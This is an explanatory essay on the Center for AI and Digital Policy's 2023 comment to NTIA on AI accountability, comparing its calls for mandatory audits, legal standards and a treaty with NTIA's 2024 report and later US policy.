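# The Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2023 comment on AI accountability and NTIA's response

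## What did NTIA ask about AI accountability in 2023, and what did CAIDP answer?

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, opened a public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) accountability. It asked how outsiders could tell whether an AI system was safe, was lawful and did what its maker claimed, and who should be responsible for the harm when it fell short. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit organisation in Washington, replied on 12 June 2023. It asked for compulsory checks on AI systems, enforceable legal standards and an international treaty. NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024.

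### What a request for comment can do

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes concern broadband access and the use of radio spectrum. In 2023 it issued a request for comment (RFC) on AI accountability. An RFC is an agency's published invitation to answer questions on a policy. Anybody may reply, and the replies go on a public website. NTIA did not propose any rule for AI companies that year, and it has no general power to regulate them. It said in its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal, that it would use the comments and other public discussions to write a report.

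So the most a commenter could get was a recommendation that Congress, the White House or another agency might act on. Commenters have a stronger position when an agency makes a binding rule. The agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer the significant ones. A report imposes no duties on anybody, so a disappointed commenter has little to challenge.

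NTIA announced the RFC on 11 April, published it two days later and gave the public until 12 June to comment. Federal guidance on AI already existed, but it was voluntary. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing AI risks, in January 2023. Binding rules were emerging elsewhere. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and the European Union was drafting its AI Act.

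### Audits, impact assessments and certifications

NTIA focused its questions on a few kinds of checks. It acknowledged in the notice that regulators and academics used the terms for these checks loosely, and it asked commenters to suggest better definitions.

An *audit* checks an AI system, or its maker's claims about it, against stated criteria. When NTIA launched the RFC, it drew a comparison with financial audits, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and reports whether the published figures can be trusted. One criterion NTIA mentioned for AI was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment discrimination practice. Under this rule, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a CV-screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 35/50,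 or 70%, so the tool fails.

An *impact assessment* is a study of whom a system may affect and how. It normally begins before anyone uses the system, while plans can still change. For example, a city considering software to detect welfare fraud would ask which claimants the software was likely to flag wrongly and how they could appeal.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a standard. The Energy Star label on a refrigerator is a familiar case: the buyer relies on the label and never sees the test results. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, recorded that the Policing Project at New York University had drawn this comparison, and another with Fair Trade coffee, in proposing labels for police technology. (Ellen Goodman was the principal author of that document, which is the NTIA report that came out of the consultation.)

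NTIA wrote in the notice that "assessment" often meant a company's internal review and "audit" often meant an external one, but that either could be internal or external. External auditors might work with the company's help and access to its models (a "white box" audit) or without either (a "black box" audit). In the final report, Goodman used "audit" only for independent evaluations. A demand for compulsory audits is much smaller if the company may audit itself, so how much a 2023 comment was asking for depends on which kind of audit the writer had in mind.

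### The 34 questions

NTIA sorted its 34 questions under six headings: the purpose of accountability measures, existing accountability models to borrow from, the systems and companies to examine, the records and access examiners need, the barriers they face, and the role of government. Many of the questions were practical, such as how often audits should take place, what they cost, who should pay for them, and how long developers should keep their records. NTIA also asked whose decisions an auditor should examine when a company buys a model from one supplier and trains it further on its own data.

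Other questions were openly political, and an industry group that wanted no new law and an advocacy group that wanted a lot of it could both use them to make their case. NTIA asked whether the lack of a federal AI law, or of a general federal privacy law, was a barrier to accountability. It asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should have quality certifications when they are released. It also asked whether accountability measures might hold back innovation or hurt American developers, and what role government policy should have, "if any". The notice covered both regulation and self-regulation, and NTIA particularly wanted views on ideas including compulsory impact assessments and audits, prizes, subsidies and purchasing rules.

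NTIA also warned that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a false sense of assurance. It noted that qualified auditors were scarce and that auditors often could not get access to the systems or the data. It thought that agreed standards might be impossible to create for some of the goals grouped under "trustworthy AI".

NTIA asked in question 1(e) whether accountability practices can "have meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". This part of the opening question mattered most for CAIDP.

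### Who replied

Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) reported roughly 1,447 written comments. Goodman later reported over 1,440 unique comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Of those 175, about 48% (roughly 84 comments) came from industry and its trade associations, 37% (65) from non-profit advocacy groups, and 15% (26) from universities and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

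The total number of comments is a poor measure of public interest in audits, because nearly half of the individual commenters wrote about copyright. They objected to developers training generative AI on creative work without consent, payment or credit. Detailed proposals on accountability came largely from organisations. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, for example, advised NTIA to plan for several overlapping accountability mechanisms (Princeton CITP, 2023). CAIDP was one of about 65 advocacy groups that commented, and industry commenters outnumbered advocacy groups.

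### CAIDP before the comment

CAIDP trains people to work on AI policy, advises international bodies such as the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and the Council of Europe, and reviews national AI policies in its report *AI and Democratic Values*. CAIDP concluded that the United States had no unified national AI policy and no legal framework to put safeguards into effect.

On 3 March 2023, three months before it answered NTIA, CAIDP (2023) made a similar case to the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal panel of outside experts that was preparing a report to the president. The statement carried the names of Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, its research director, and Wonki Min, a board member. Rotenberg and Hickok had written together on US policy the year before, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. CAIDP had also called the Blueprint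 for an AI Bill of Rights possibly the country's most significant AI policy initiative.

The March statement asked the committee for five things:

- to carry forward President Biden's call for laws on algorithmic transparency and bias
- to put the Blueprint into effect, with legislation behind it
- to implement the OECD's AI principles, which the United States had already endorsed
- to get the White House budget office moving on overdue rules for federal agencies' own use of AI
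- to adopt CAIDP's standing recommendations to governments, among them a legally binding international convention on AI

Almost everything on that list was a commitment the government had already made, or at least a text it had already published. CAIDP complained that nobody had turned these into law. The statement also discussed procedure at some length. CAIDP accused the committee of failing to comply with the federal law on advisory committees, objected to its hiring a private contractor to write its recommendations, and urged it to let the public comment on a draft.

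Later that month CAIDP sought enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its complaint asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then the company's newest model. The complaint had to rely on general consumer-protection law because Congress had passed no statute setting safety requirements for such a product. CAIDP was not optimistic about this route either, having criticised the FTC in its review of US policy for failing to act on several earlier complaints about AI.

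### The six points

CAIDP condensed its comment to NTIA into a six-point summary, CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), and the account that follows rests on that summary. In CAIDP's order, the points are these:

1. Companies should not release AI products that are not safe. President Biden, CAIDP noted, had said at least twice that companies have this responsibility.
2. Accountability practices must centre on people and protect fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
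3. They must incorporate best practices from the Universal Guidelines for AI (twelve principles that a coalition called the Public Voice issued in 2018), the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.
4. Impact assessments, audits and certifications should be mandatory throughout a system's life. The aim is that outsiders can see how the system works, examine it, contest its decisions and trace how it reached them.
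5. The law should set standards for AI accountability. Without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies, accountability practices will have no meaningful effect.
6. The United States should support a comprehensive international treaty on AI that covers both the public and the private sector.

These points are more closely related than their numbering suggests, and they start from a position the government had already accepted. When NTIA launched the RFC, it wrote that companies must make sure their AI products are safe before offering them, and it compared AI with food and cars, which nobody may sell without some assurance of safety. CAIDP, in effect, asked what it would take to make that statement true.

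A company can declare its own product safe, so someone else has to check it. The check should be compulsory because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. It also needs set criteria, because an auditor who can choose the criteria can pass almost any product. Rights, democratic values and the three international texts establish what the auditor should look for, and legal standards are supposed to define what counts as passing. Finally, failing has to have consequences. The maker of the CV-screening tool that passed women at 70% of the rate for men could pay for the audit, read the result and keep selling the tool if no law obliged it to fix the tool, withdraw it or compensate anyone.

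Hiring is one of the easier cases, since discrimination law already supplies a benchmark and a route to court. CAIDP's argument has more force where no such law exists, but it is also least complete there, because the texts CAIDP wanted to build on are statements of principle. Under the OECD's accountability principle, those who build and run AI systems should answer for the systems' proper functioning, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. Before an auditor could pass or fail a particular chatbot on that principle, someone would have to set thresholds, and NTIA had already warned that this might not be possible for some goals.

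The sentence about remedies is the most important, and it reads as a direct answer to question 1(e). CAIDP repeated NTIA's phrase "meaningful impact" and answered with a flat no, but it changed one term. NTIA had asked about enforceable risk *thresholds*, which are levels of risk that a system may not exceed. CAIDP wrote instead of enforceable *remedies*, which a court or regulator can order once something has gone wrong. A threshold can keep a product off the market before it hurts anybody, while a remedy mostly works afterwards, although the prospect of one may make a company more careful. Since CAIDP opened by saying that unsafe products should never reach the public, it presumably needs both.

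CAIDP's claim of "no meaningful impact" is probably too strong. In a 2019 paper that NTIA cited in the RFC, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that companies whose face-analysis products an earlier audit had publicly named as biased had since reduced their error rates, although no law forced them to. So embarrassment can work, at least on well-known firms with a fault that is easy to measure. The weaker claim that nobody can count on accountability without legal backing is consistent with this example and would still support everything else in the comment.

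The treaty is less important to the argument. It mainly adds broader coverage, because it would bind governments that use AI as well as companies that sell it, and would do so in more than one country. NTIA had asked about both matters in its questions on AI in public programmes and on uniform requirements across jurisdictions.

### CAIDP's advice to other commenters

On the same web page as the summary, CAIDP also published advice for others considering a comment to NTIA. The advice was written before the deadline, and its requests differ from those in CAIDP's own comment. In the advice, CAIDP recommends federal legislation based on the Universal Guidelines. In the summary, it asks for legal standards and, separately, for accountability practices that draw on the Universal Guidelines and two other texts. The advice also names the treaty that the Council of Europe was then negotiating, while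 the summary mentions only a comprehensive international treaty. NTIA's response to the comment is therefore better judged against the six points than against the wider list in the advice.

CAIDP advised commenters to read the notice, answer only the questions they knew something about, give evidence, and make concrete recommendations. Its last piece of advice was to evaluate the outcome, because an agency that asks for views may disagree with them but owes a "reasoned response" to the recommendations it receives.

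Courts enforce something close to this in binding rulemaking. For an RFC that leads only to a report, it is a standard of good practice, much like the one CAIDP had urged on the advisory committee in March, but it is still reasonable to hold NTIA to it. Goodman recorded that an NTIA employee read every comment, which is more than many agencies can promise, but the standard also calls for reasons for accepting or rejecting a proposal. With more than 1,440 comments, NTIA could hardly have answered each writer by name, but it could address each serious proposal, whoever had made it, and explain its decision.

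## Should AI audits be required by law, and how far did NTIA agree?

In the summary of its comment, CAIDP asked for mandatory checks on AI systems and made no exception for low-risk ones. NTIA agreed that the law should require some checks, but only on high-risk systems, and only where an agency sees a need and has the power to act.

### Why CAIDP wanted compulsion

CAIDP wanted impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. A single check before release would miss a lot, because AI systems change afterwards. A customer may retrain a model on its own data or use it for a job the developer never tested. The Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, told NTIA that checks before deployment were not enough for this reason, and Goodman accepted that some risks appear only in use.

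CAIDP objected that the existing federal guidance, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, "is voluntary which does not set adequate and appropriate incentives for accountability" (p. 4, in a passage that Goodman quoted). It suggested certification programmes under a federal AI law. Presumably its reasoning was that much of the harm from a bad system falls on people who never bought it, such as rejected job applicants, so the developer pays the full cost of looking for a fault and gains little from finding it. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a company could follow all of it and still release a system that most outsiders would call unsafe.

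The demand that unsafe products stay off the market goes further, because it reverses the burden of proof. A person harmed by an AI system usually has to show that the system was at fault. Three other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued in a joint paper that companies should have to prove their products harmless. Goodman quoted them with approval and wrote that those who build and deploy AI should have to prove that it is trustworthy and performs as claimed. But showing that a product performs as claimed is much easier than showing that it is harmless, and she treated checking claims as the minimum for any audit.

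### The objections, and how well they stand up

NTIA received two detailed comments making the opposing case on the same day as CAIDP's comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the main American business lobby, expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wanted regulators to enforce existing laws.

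Both organisations worried that rules would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. When NTIA published its report in March 2024, the Center's Hodan Omaar said that voluntary frameworks were more adaptable and more effective (ITIF, *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report*, 2024). But a law can require audits and leave the criteria to a body that updates them. American financial audits work this way, as Goodman described. A private board writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator (the Securities and Exchange Commission) recognises them, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors. Public companies cannot opt out, although the standards keep changing. Voluntary standards are not especially quick to produce either, since the International Organization for Standardization usually needs about three years for each one.

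The U.S. Chamber of Commerce somewhat weakened its own case for a voluntary framework when it was asked what AI policy could learn from finance. It praised the strict compliance standards and active supervision that banks face, and said that bank examiners fix risks before consumers get hurt.

The argument from existing law is stronger. The Center for Data Innovation compared AI to a knife, which chefs, soldiers and surgeons use differently. Regulators have separate rules for scalpels and kitchen knives but no general knife law. The group wanted regulators to apply their current powers to AI, look for gaps, and fill any they found with narrow, sector-specific rules. Four federal agencies had already said in April 2023 that their existing powers covered automated systems.

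A claim under existing law needs evidence, but a rejected applicant may not know that an AI system played any part in the decision, let alone have the figures to prove discrimination. Attorneys general from 23 states and territories told NTIA that compulsory disclosure about high-risk systems would help people judge whether the systems were fair. An audit requirement could also help, by producing the facts that such a claim needs. This objection is therefore a much stronger argument against writing a whole new code of AI offences than against requiring audits.

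CAIDP's summary does least to answer the objection about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said an audit or assessment could cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which vendors would pass on to customers, and warned that small companies might merge or never enter the market. Omaar complained that firms would hire auditors and lawyers instead of developers and engineers. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that the costs were modest compared with those of developing a system. Goodman collected several ways to reduce audit costs, including shared auditing standards, reuse of a company's internal checks, and limits on the data an auditor may request.

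Mandatory audits would be a heavier burden for vendors with few customers. Suppose an audit costs $350,000. A vendor with 700 customers can recover that by charging each of them $500, while a vendor with ten customers has to charge each $35,000. This is a good reason to require audits only for high-risk systems or to subsidise the audits.

Another worry was that auditors would only tick boxes. Princeton CITP shared NTIA's view that the field had not agreed on what an audit involves, which makes box-ticking easy. Goodman and Julia Trehu had coined "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. Some supporters of tough regulation were also wary of audits. The joint paper from Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC warned that schemes relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies.

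Auditors can already test specific claims, such as a stated error rate, and consumer-protection law already punishes false ones. For broader qualities, Goodman wanted auditors to publish their criteria and methods so that readers could judge the results. She also argued that requiring evaluations would encourage better ones. This seems right, since few companies will pay to develop auditing methods that nobody has to use.

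Fairness is harder to audit. The Center for Data Innovation gave the example of two housing authorities that use AI to distribute money for preventing evictions. One system minimises the total number of families evicted. The other gives as much help as it can to the family at greatest risk, then to the next, until the money runs out. Both work without error but help different people, and an auditor cannot say which is fair without making a political choice. The Center concluded that nobody should audit against a single fixed definition of fairness. CAIDP could answer that political choices belong in legislation, which is what it meant by legal standards, but it does not say in its summary what those standards should be.

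### NTIA's accountability chain

Goodman organised the NTIA report around three steps. Developers supply information through documents, public disclosures and access to their systems. Evaluators use this information to test the systems. Courts, regulators and customers then act on the findings.

A failure early in the accountability process undermines the later steps. Meta's published description of its first LLaMA language model listed the percentage of training data from each source. For Llama 2, the company said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products and services. An evaluator who wanted to compare the two models would have lacked the information to begin.

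NTIA made eight recommendations to the federal government:

1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors.
2. Improve standard disclosures, for instance with "nutrition labels" for AI systems.
3. Work out how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether they need additions.
4. Pay for people and tools, including test data, computing power and trained staff.
5. Fund research on testing AI systems and tracing their output.
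6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed".
7. Build a capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, which could include registries of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits.
8. Require federal contractors and grant recipients to manage their AI responsibly.

NTIA classed only the last three recommendations as regulatory requirements. The accountability chain is least developed at the stage CAIDP cared about most, consequences. Goodman listed open questions about liability, such as whether an auditor should pay for a faulty audit, but said the subject was largely beyond the report's scope. The third recommendation in effect leaves it to agencies to make recommendations. On enforcement, she argued that better information would make every regulator's job easier, but declined to comment on how enforcement should be organised.

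NTIA was also cautious about certification. Goodman thought it impractical to require certificates for all AI systems, and noted a concern that mandatory approval before release could protect established companies from new competitors. She gave more attention to certifying auditors, which CAIDP's summary does not mention. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audit services, wanted auditors to be liable for false assurances. Other commenters wanted to borrow the independence rules that govern financial auditors. Strict rules would shrink the already small supply of qualified people, but loose rules would let companies influence the auditors they pay. NTIA did not decide how strict the rules should be, and left the certification of auditors to the guidelines in its first recommendation.

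### What "as needed" leaves open

NTIA's sixth recommendation comes closest to CAIDP's position. In it, NTIA recommends that agencies use "existing and/or new authorities" to require evaluations of high-risk AI. Goodman explained that a system's risk depends on where and how people use it, and that some systems should be evaluated before release and continuously afterwards. To that extent, NTIA accepted mandatory evaluations, outside scrutiny and checks throughout a system's life.

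The qualifications weaken this considerably. NTIA wrote "as needed" without specifying who judges the need or by what test. It also wrote that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances", so even a system that everybody agrees is high-risk might be exempt. NTIA set no deadline and did not say what should happen to a system that fails.

Earlier in the report, Goodman wrote that NTIA wanted audits for designated high-risk systems, "regulatory authority permitting". This version is firmer because it drops "in some circumstances", but its larger problem is that an agency can order an audit only if Congress has given it the power. Where no agency has that power, the recommendation changes nothing until Congress acts. NTIA acknowledged that some agencies would need new powers, but it did not propose a general AI statute to provide them, although it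 did call for a federal privacy law.

### Where NTIA cited CAIDP

CAIDP's name appears only once in the first four chapters of the NTIA report, which cover the comments, evaluations, liability and enforcement. Footnote 205, in a discussion of technical standards, contains the criticism of the NIST framework quoted above. Many standards describe how to measure a risk but don't set an acceptable level, so complying with one does not show that a product is acceptable. Goodman concluded that separate legal requirements were necessary "to set norms and compel adherence", and cited a passage from the NIST framework and then CAIDP in support.

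This was close to CAIDP's central argument, and NTIA presented it as its own view. One footnote is not enough to show that CAIDP persuaded anyone, particularly when NIST's own document suggested the same thing.

Goodman did not list CAIDP in footnote 50, the more obvious place for it, which supports her statement that many commenters insisted on mandatory measures. The omission probably means little, because such footnotes only give examples. Industry was not united against mandatory measures. Footnote 50 cites the AI developer Anthropic, which wanted compulsory adversarial testing before release, and the accounting firm PwC, which wanted companies either to disclose outside assurance or to explain that they had none. The next footnote, on commenters who preferred voluntary commitments, includes the Chamber and OpenAI.

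### An illustration: one CV-screening tool under three schemes

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells the CV-screening tool from the earlier example, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through it. The tool passes 500 men and 350 women. Under the four-fifths rule, it would have to pass at least 400 women, so it falls 50 short.

Under the voluntary NIST framework, the vendor can choose whether to measure this gap. If it does, it decides whether the gap is tolerable, and it can keep selling the tool. An employer using the tool could still lose a discrimination case, but only if a rejected woman learned enough to bring one.

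Under NTIA's sixth recommendation, an agency would first have to treat hiring tools as high-risk, which is fairly likely, and would then need the power to order an evaluation. The obvious agency is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. But Congress never gave it the power to write substantive rules under the main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Commission can investigate a complaint against an employer, but requiring vendors in general to have their tools evaluated before sale would probably take a new law.

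Under CAIDP's scheme, the vendor would have to assess the tool's likely effects before launch and then have it audited. If the law adopted the four-fifths rule as its pass mark, the tool would fail, and the vendor could not sell it until women's pass rate reached 40%. The tool would be checked again after each significant update, and rejected applicants could seek a remedy. All of this depends on the law setting a pass mark, which New York City's bias-audit law does not do. That law requires an employer to publish a summary of the results but lets it keep using the tool even if the results are bad.

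A tool that passes an audit could still do harm if many firms share it. The Center for Data Innovation reported that more than 700 companies relied on a single vendor's product to screen CVs. It cited research showing that hiring decisions can get worse overall when many firms use the same tool, even if that tool is more accurate than the alternatives, because the firms no longer make independent judgements. An audit of the product alone would miss this effect, but NTIA's proposed registry of high-risk uses might at least show how many employers depended on the same tool.

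### Federal action since March 2024

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) acted first, but only on the government's own use of AI. On 28 March 2024, a day after NTIA published its report, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, the kind of guidance CAIDP had called overdue a year earlier. Agencies had to assess the impact of AI that affected people's rights or safety, test it in realistic conditions and have someone independent of its developers evaluate it. The evaluator could work for the same agency. An agency that could not comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

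President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. It had also directed NIST to write testing guidance, which NTIA counted towards the first recommendation.

Federal agencies must still assess some of the AI they use, but the requirement has been reduced. In April 2025 OMB replaced its guidance with memorandum M-25-21, which applies to a single category called high-impact AI. Agencies must test these systems before use, write impact assessments and monitor the results, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind a company that sells to private customers.

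For those companies the question has moved to Congress. By early December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent, with power to block dangerous models. They differ on the points that CAIDP raised in 2023:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave CAIDP's complaint about missing legal standards largely unanswered.
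- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to CAIDP's demand that unsafe products stay off the market.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which gives it the clearest remedy of the three.

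All three proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. An ordinary CV-screening tool would probably fall outside them, so its vendor could still choose whether to follow the NIST framework.

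## Which AI uses did CAIDP want banned, and did NTIA take up the Universal Guidelines?

In its six-point summary, CAIDP does not name any AI use that the law should ban, but it asks for accountability practices that draw on the Universal Guidelines for AI. Two of those twelve guidelines are prohibitions, one on secret profiling and the other on national governments giving people a single general-purpose score. None of NTIA's eight recommendations would ban any AI use outright, and none mentions the Universal Guidelines.

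### Where the Universal Guidelines came from

The Guidelines came from a coalition called the Public Voice, not from CAIDP. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had set up the coalition to give civil society a say in internet policy. The Public Voice issued the Guidelines in Brussels on 23 October 2018, at the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners. Marc Rotenberg, later CAIDP's president, was running EPIC at the time. Three days later, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), EPIC asked the US National Science Foundation to adopt the Guidelines across its funding and research, and reported that more than 250 organisations and experts from over 30 countries had endorsed them.

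CAIDP later took over much of the campaigning for the guidelines. In October 2023, four months after its comment to NTIA, it held a fifth-anniversary conference and reopened the list of endorsements, according to CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023). It said that many of the principles had since entered national laws and international frameworks, and that newer issues such as sustainability and gender equity had emerged. By mid-November, the new individual signatories came from 41 countries, though at least 15 of the signatories gave CAIDP as their affiliation.

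The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contain twelve principles: two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. People have the right to know the basis of an AI decision about them and to have a person make the final decision. Institutions that fund, build or use AI must say who is responsible for a system, avoid unfair bias, evaluate the system before using it, and make sure its decisions are accurate. They must also check their data, control physical dangers, guard against hackers, and shut the system down if humans can no longer control it.

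Most of the guidelines govern how an institution runs an AI system, but the prohibitions and what the coalition called the termination obligation, a duty to shut a system down, determine whether it may run the system at all.

### Secret profiling

Under the Guidelines, no institution may set up or keep a secret profiling system. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) explains that an AI system typically has a great deal of information about a person, who may not even know which organisation operates it. Outsiders cannot hold anyone to account for a system if they don't know it exists.

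The rule targets secrecy more than profiling. A retailer that openly profiles its customers complies, however intrusive the profiles are, although some of the other guidelines might still prohibit what it does. The idea predates modern AI. In 1973, a US government advisory committee proposed that no record-keeping system on individuals should exist in secret, and the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to publish notices describing their systems.

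The Public Voice coalition's 9 October draft of the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) would have banned any secret *profile* on an individual, so a police force could hardly have kept a confidential file on a suspect. The wording changed shortly before the launch, and the final text bans secret *systems* instead. A police force could presumably announce that it runs a profiling system and still keep the individual files secret. The coalition wrote no exception for criminal investigations or national security, so a completely covert intelligence system would still break the rule.

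### Unitary scoring

The other prohibition bars national governments from giving their citizens or residents a general-purpose score. The Public Voice compared these scores to universal identifiers, such as a single identity number that every office uses. Data protection law already discourages these identifiers because they make it easy to link a person's records. A general-purpose score links the records and also fixes in advance how a person will fare in many parts of life.

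Suppose a government scores its residents out of 1,000 and deducts 50 points for an unpaid fine. Someone with 630 points drops to 580. If public housing, student loans and long-distance train tickets all require 600 points, one fine makes that person ineligible for all three, even though it is very weak evidence of whether they would repay a loan. If the fine was a clerical error, three separate offices repeat the error, and each can say that it only applied the score.

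The coalition limited this ban to national governments, which leaves out states, provinces and cities. It saw some risk of unitary scores in the private sector, but thought competition and regulation might conceivably keep those in check, whereas nothing could counterbalance a government's score. The point about competition is weak. American lenders, landlords and car insurers commonly use credit-based scores, and the people scored are not customers of the companies that calculate the scores, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

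The Public Voice's draft had gone further and would have banned national governments from keeping any "score" on their people, including a tax agency's ranking of returns by their likelihood of error or a prison service's estimate of who will reoffend. Adding the term "general-purpose" lets governments keep scores for a single purpose, subject instead to the guidelines on fairness and accuracy. The narrower ban is much easier to defend, since few people would want tax inspectors to pick returns at random. But it leaves a loophole, because a government could keep a dozen narrow scores and let its agencies share them.

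Many readers in 2018 would have thought of China's social credit system. The coalition named no country in its memorandum, and China had no single national score for individuals. The ban was mostly preventive, which made it easy for governments to accept.

### The duty to shut a system down

The termination obligation requires an institution to end a system if human control of it "is no longer possible". EPIC explained that this applies to software that advises human decision-makers as well as to autonomous machines such as vehicles and weapons. It acknowledged that researchers still needed to develop tools for detecting when humans had lost control. Until they do, an institution and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether the institution must end a system.

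The Public Voice's draft required an institution that "will lose control" of a system to terminate it, so the institution would have had to act on a forecast. The final text requires termination only once control has been lost, when shutting the system down may be difficult or impossible.

The final text partly makes up for this with another late change, a duty to evaluate a system before using it, which the draft lacked. The Public Voice said a central purpose of the evaluation was to decide whether the system should exist at all. If the evaluation reveals substantial risks, the project should stop. This amounts to a case-by-case ban, and it was the guideline CAIDP quoted to people considering writing to NTIA.

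### What an audit cannot settle

Facial recognition shows how a ban differs from an audit. NIST has tested the accuracy of commercial facial recognition since 2002 and, as Goodman noted, has found that accuracy can vary with a person's race or gender. Developers can work on that problem. But eight months before CAIDP commented to NTIA, Rotenberg (2022) had urged the National AI Advisory Committee to support a halt to facial recognition for mass surveillance. If anything, better accuracy strengthens the case for a halt, because a more accurate system tracks people more effectively.

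An auditor tests a system against criteria, but a legislature that bans a use has decided that the use is wrong however well the system works. Goodman's checklist for AI audits starts with whether the system is fit for purpose, then covers risks, data, internal controls and disclosure. A national scoring system could do well on nearly all of these points if the government kept accurate records and explained the score in plain language.

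An auditor could still object on human-rights grounds, since Goodman included the protection of human and civil rights among the subjects commenters wanted evaluations to cover. But to fail the system on those grounds, the auditor would need a legal standard under which general-purpose scoring violates people's rights, and that standard would itself ban such scoring.

The Universal Guidelines would not have given Rotenberg the halt he wanted. They prohibit secret profiling and general-purpose scoring by national governments, but a city that put up a sign under every camera would not be profiling people in secret, and matching faces is not the same as scoring them. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which CAIDP also cited in its summary, goes further. UNESCO's member states agreed in November 2021 that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and they did not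 limit this to national governments or general-purpose scores. The OECD's AI principles, the remaining text CAIDP listed, contain no prohibitions.

Like CAIDP, Consumer Reports (2023), an American consumer organisation, thought that accountability measures had limits. It told NTIA that some uses of AI may be too harmful for such measures to handle, and that regulators may want to restrict, suspend or ban them. It cited the European Parliament's proposals on social scoring, predictive policing and remote biometric identification as examples.

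### The case against bans

Legislators have to define a banned use in advance, which is hard. The scoring rule, for example, is difficult to word without outlawing ordinary tax enforcement or leaving an easy loophole. Banning a technology is cruder still, because people can use the same face-matching software to unlock a phone, find a missing child or follow a protester home. And if legislators ban a use because current systems are unreliable, the ban stays in force after the systems improve until someone persuades them to repeal it.

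NTIA preferred scrutiny that increases with risk. Goodman described a proposed "baseline plus" approach, in which every system meets some basic requirements and riskier ones meet more. She concluded that tiers like these keep obligations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. Some commenters wanted the tiers based on a system's effect on rights or safety, and others on the model's capabilities. Industry was comfortable with this approach. SIIA (2023), a trade association for software and information companies, said it could not overemphasise the importance of calibrating policy to each system's risk.

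NTIA's tiered approach takes account of context, directs scarce auditors to the systems that need them most, and lets regulators make adjustments without declaring a whole practice illegal. But it is a poor argument against bans, because a ban can be the top tier. The European Union designed its AI Act that way, with a short list of prohibited practices above a longer list of high-risk ones. NTIA's highest tier is independent evaluation before release, which can delay a system but does not prohibit it.

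The argument for banning a system is strongest when the harm comes from its purpose rather than its faults. General-purpose scoring by a government is a good example, since even a more accurate score would let one part of a person's life determine the rest. The argument is weaker for secret profiling, because a strict disclosure law with penalties could end the secrecy and prevent most of the harm that a ban would.

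### What NTIA took up

Goodman does not mention the Universal Guidelines, the UNESCO recommendation or an AI treaty in the first three chapters of the NTIA report, which cover the background, the comments and the evaluation of AI systems. She summarises the EU AI Act in her introduction, including its rules on certification, transparency and audits, but leaves out its bans.

She does quote the OECD's transparency principle, which says that people harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information about "the factors, and the logic" behind its decision to challenge it. The first of the Universal Guidelines similarly gives people access to the factors and the logic. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, the year after the Guidelines came out, but European data protection law already required companies to explain the logic of automated decisions. The shared wording is therefore weak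 evidence that the Guidelines influenced anyone.

Several other guidelines have counterparts in the NTIA report. Goodman's list of subjects for evaluation includes data quality, security, human oversight, and a human fallback for people a system affects. These were all common in AI policy by 2024, and NTIA could have taken them from the NIST framework or the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

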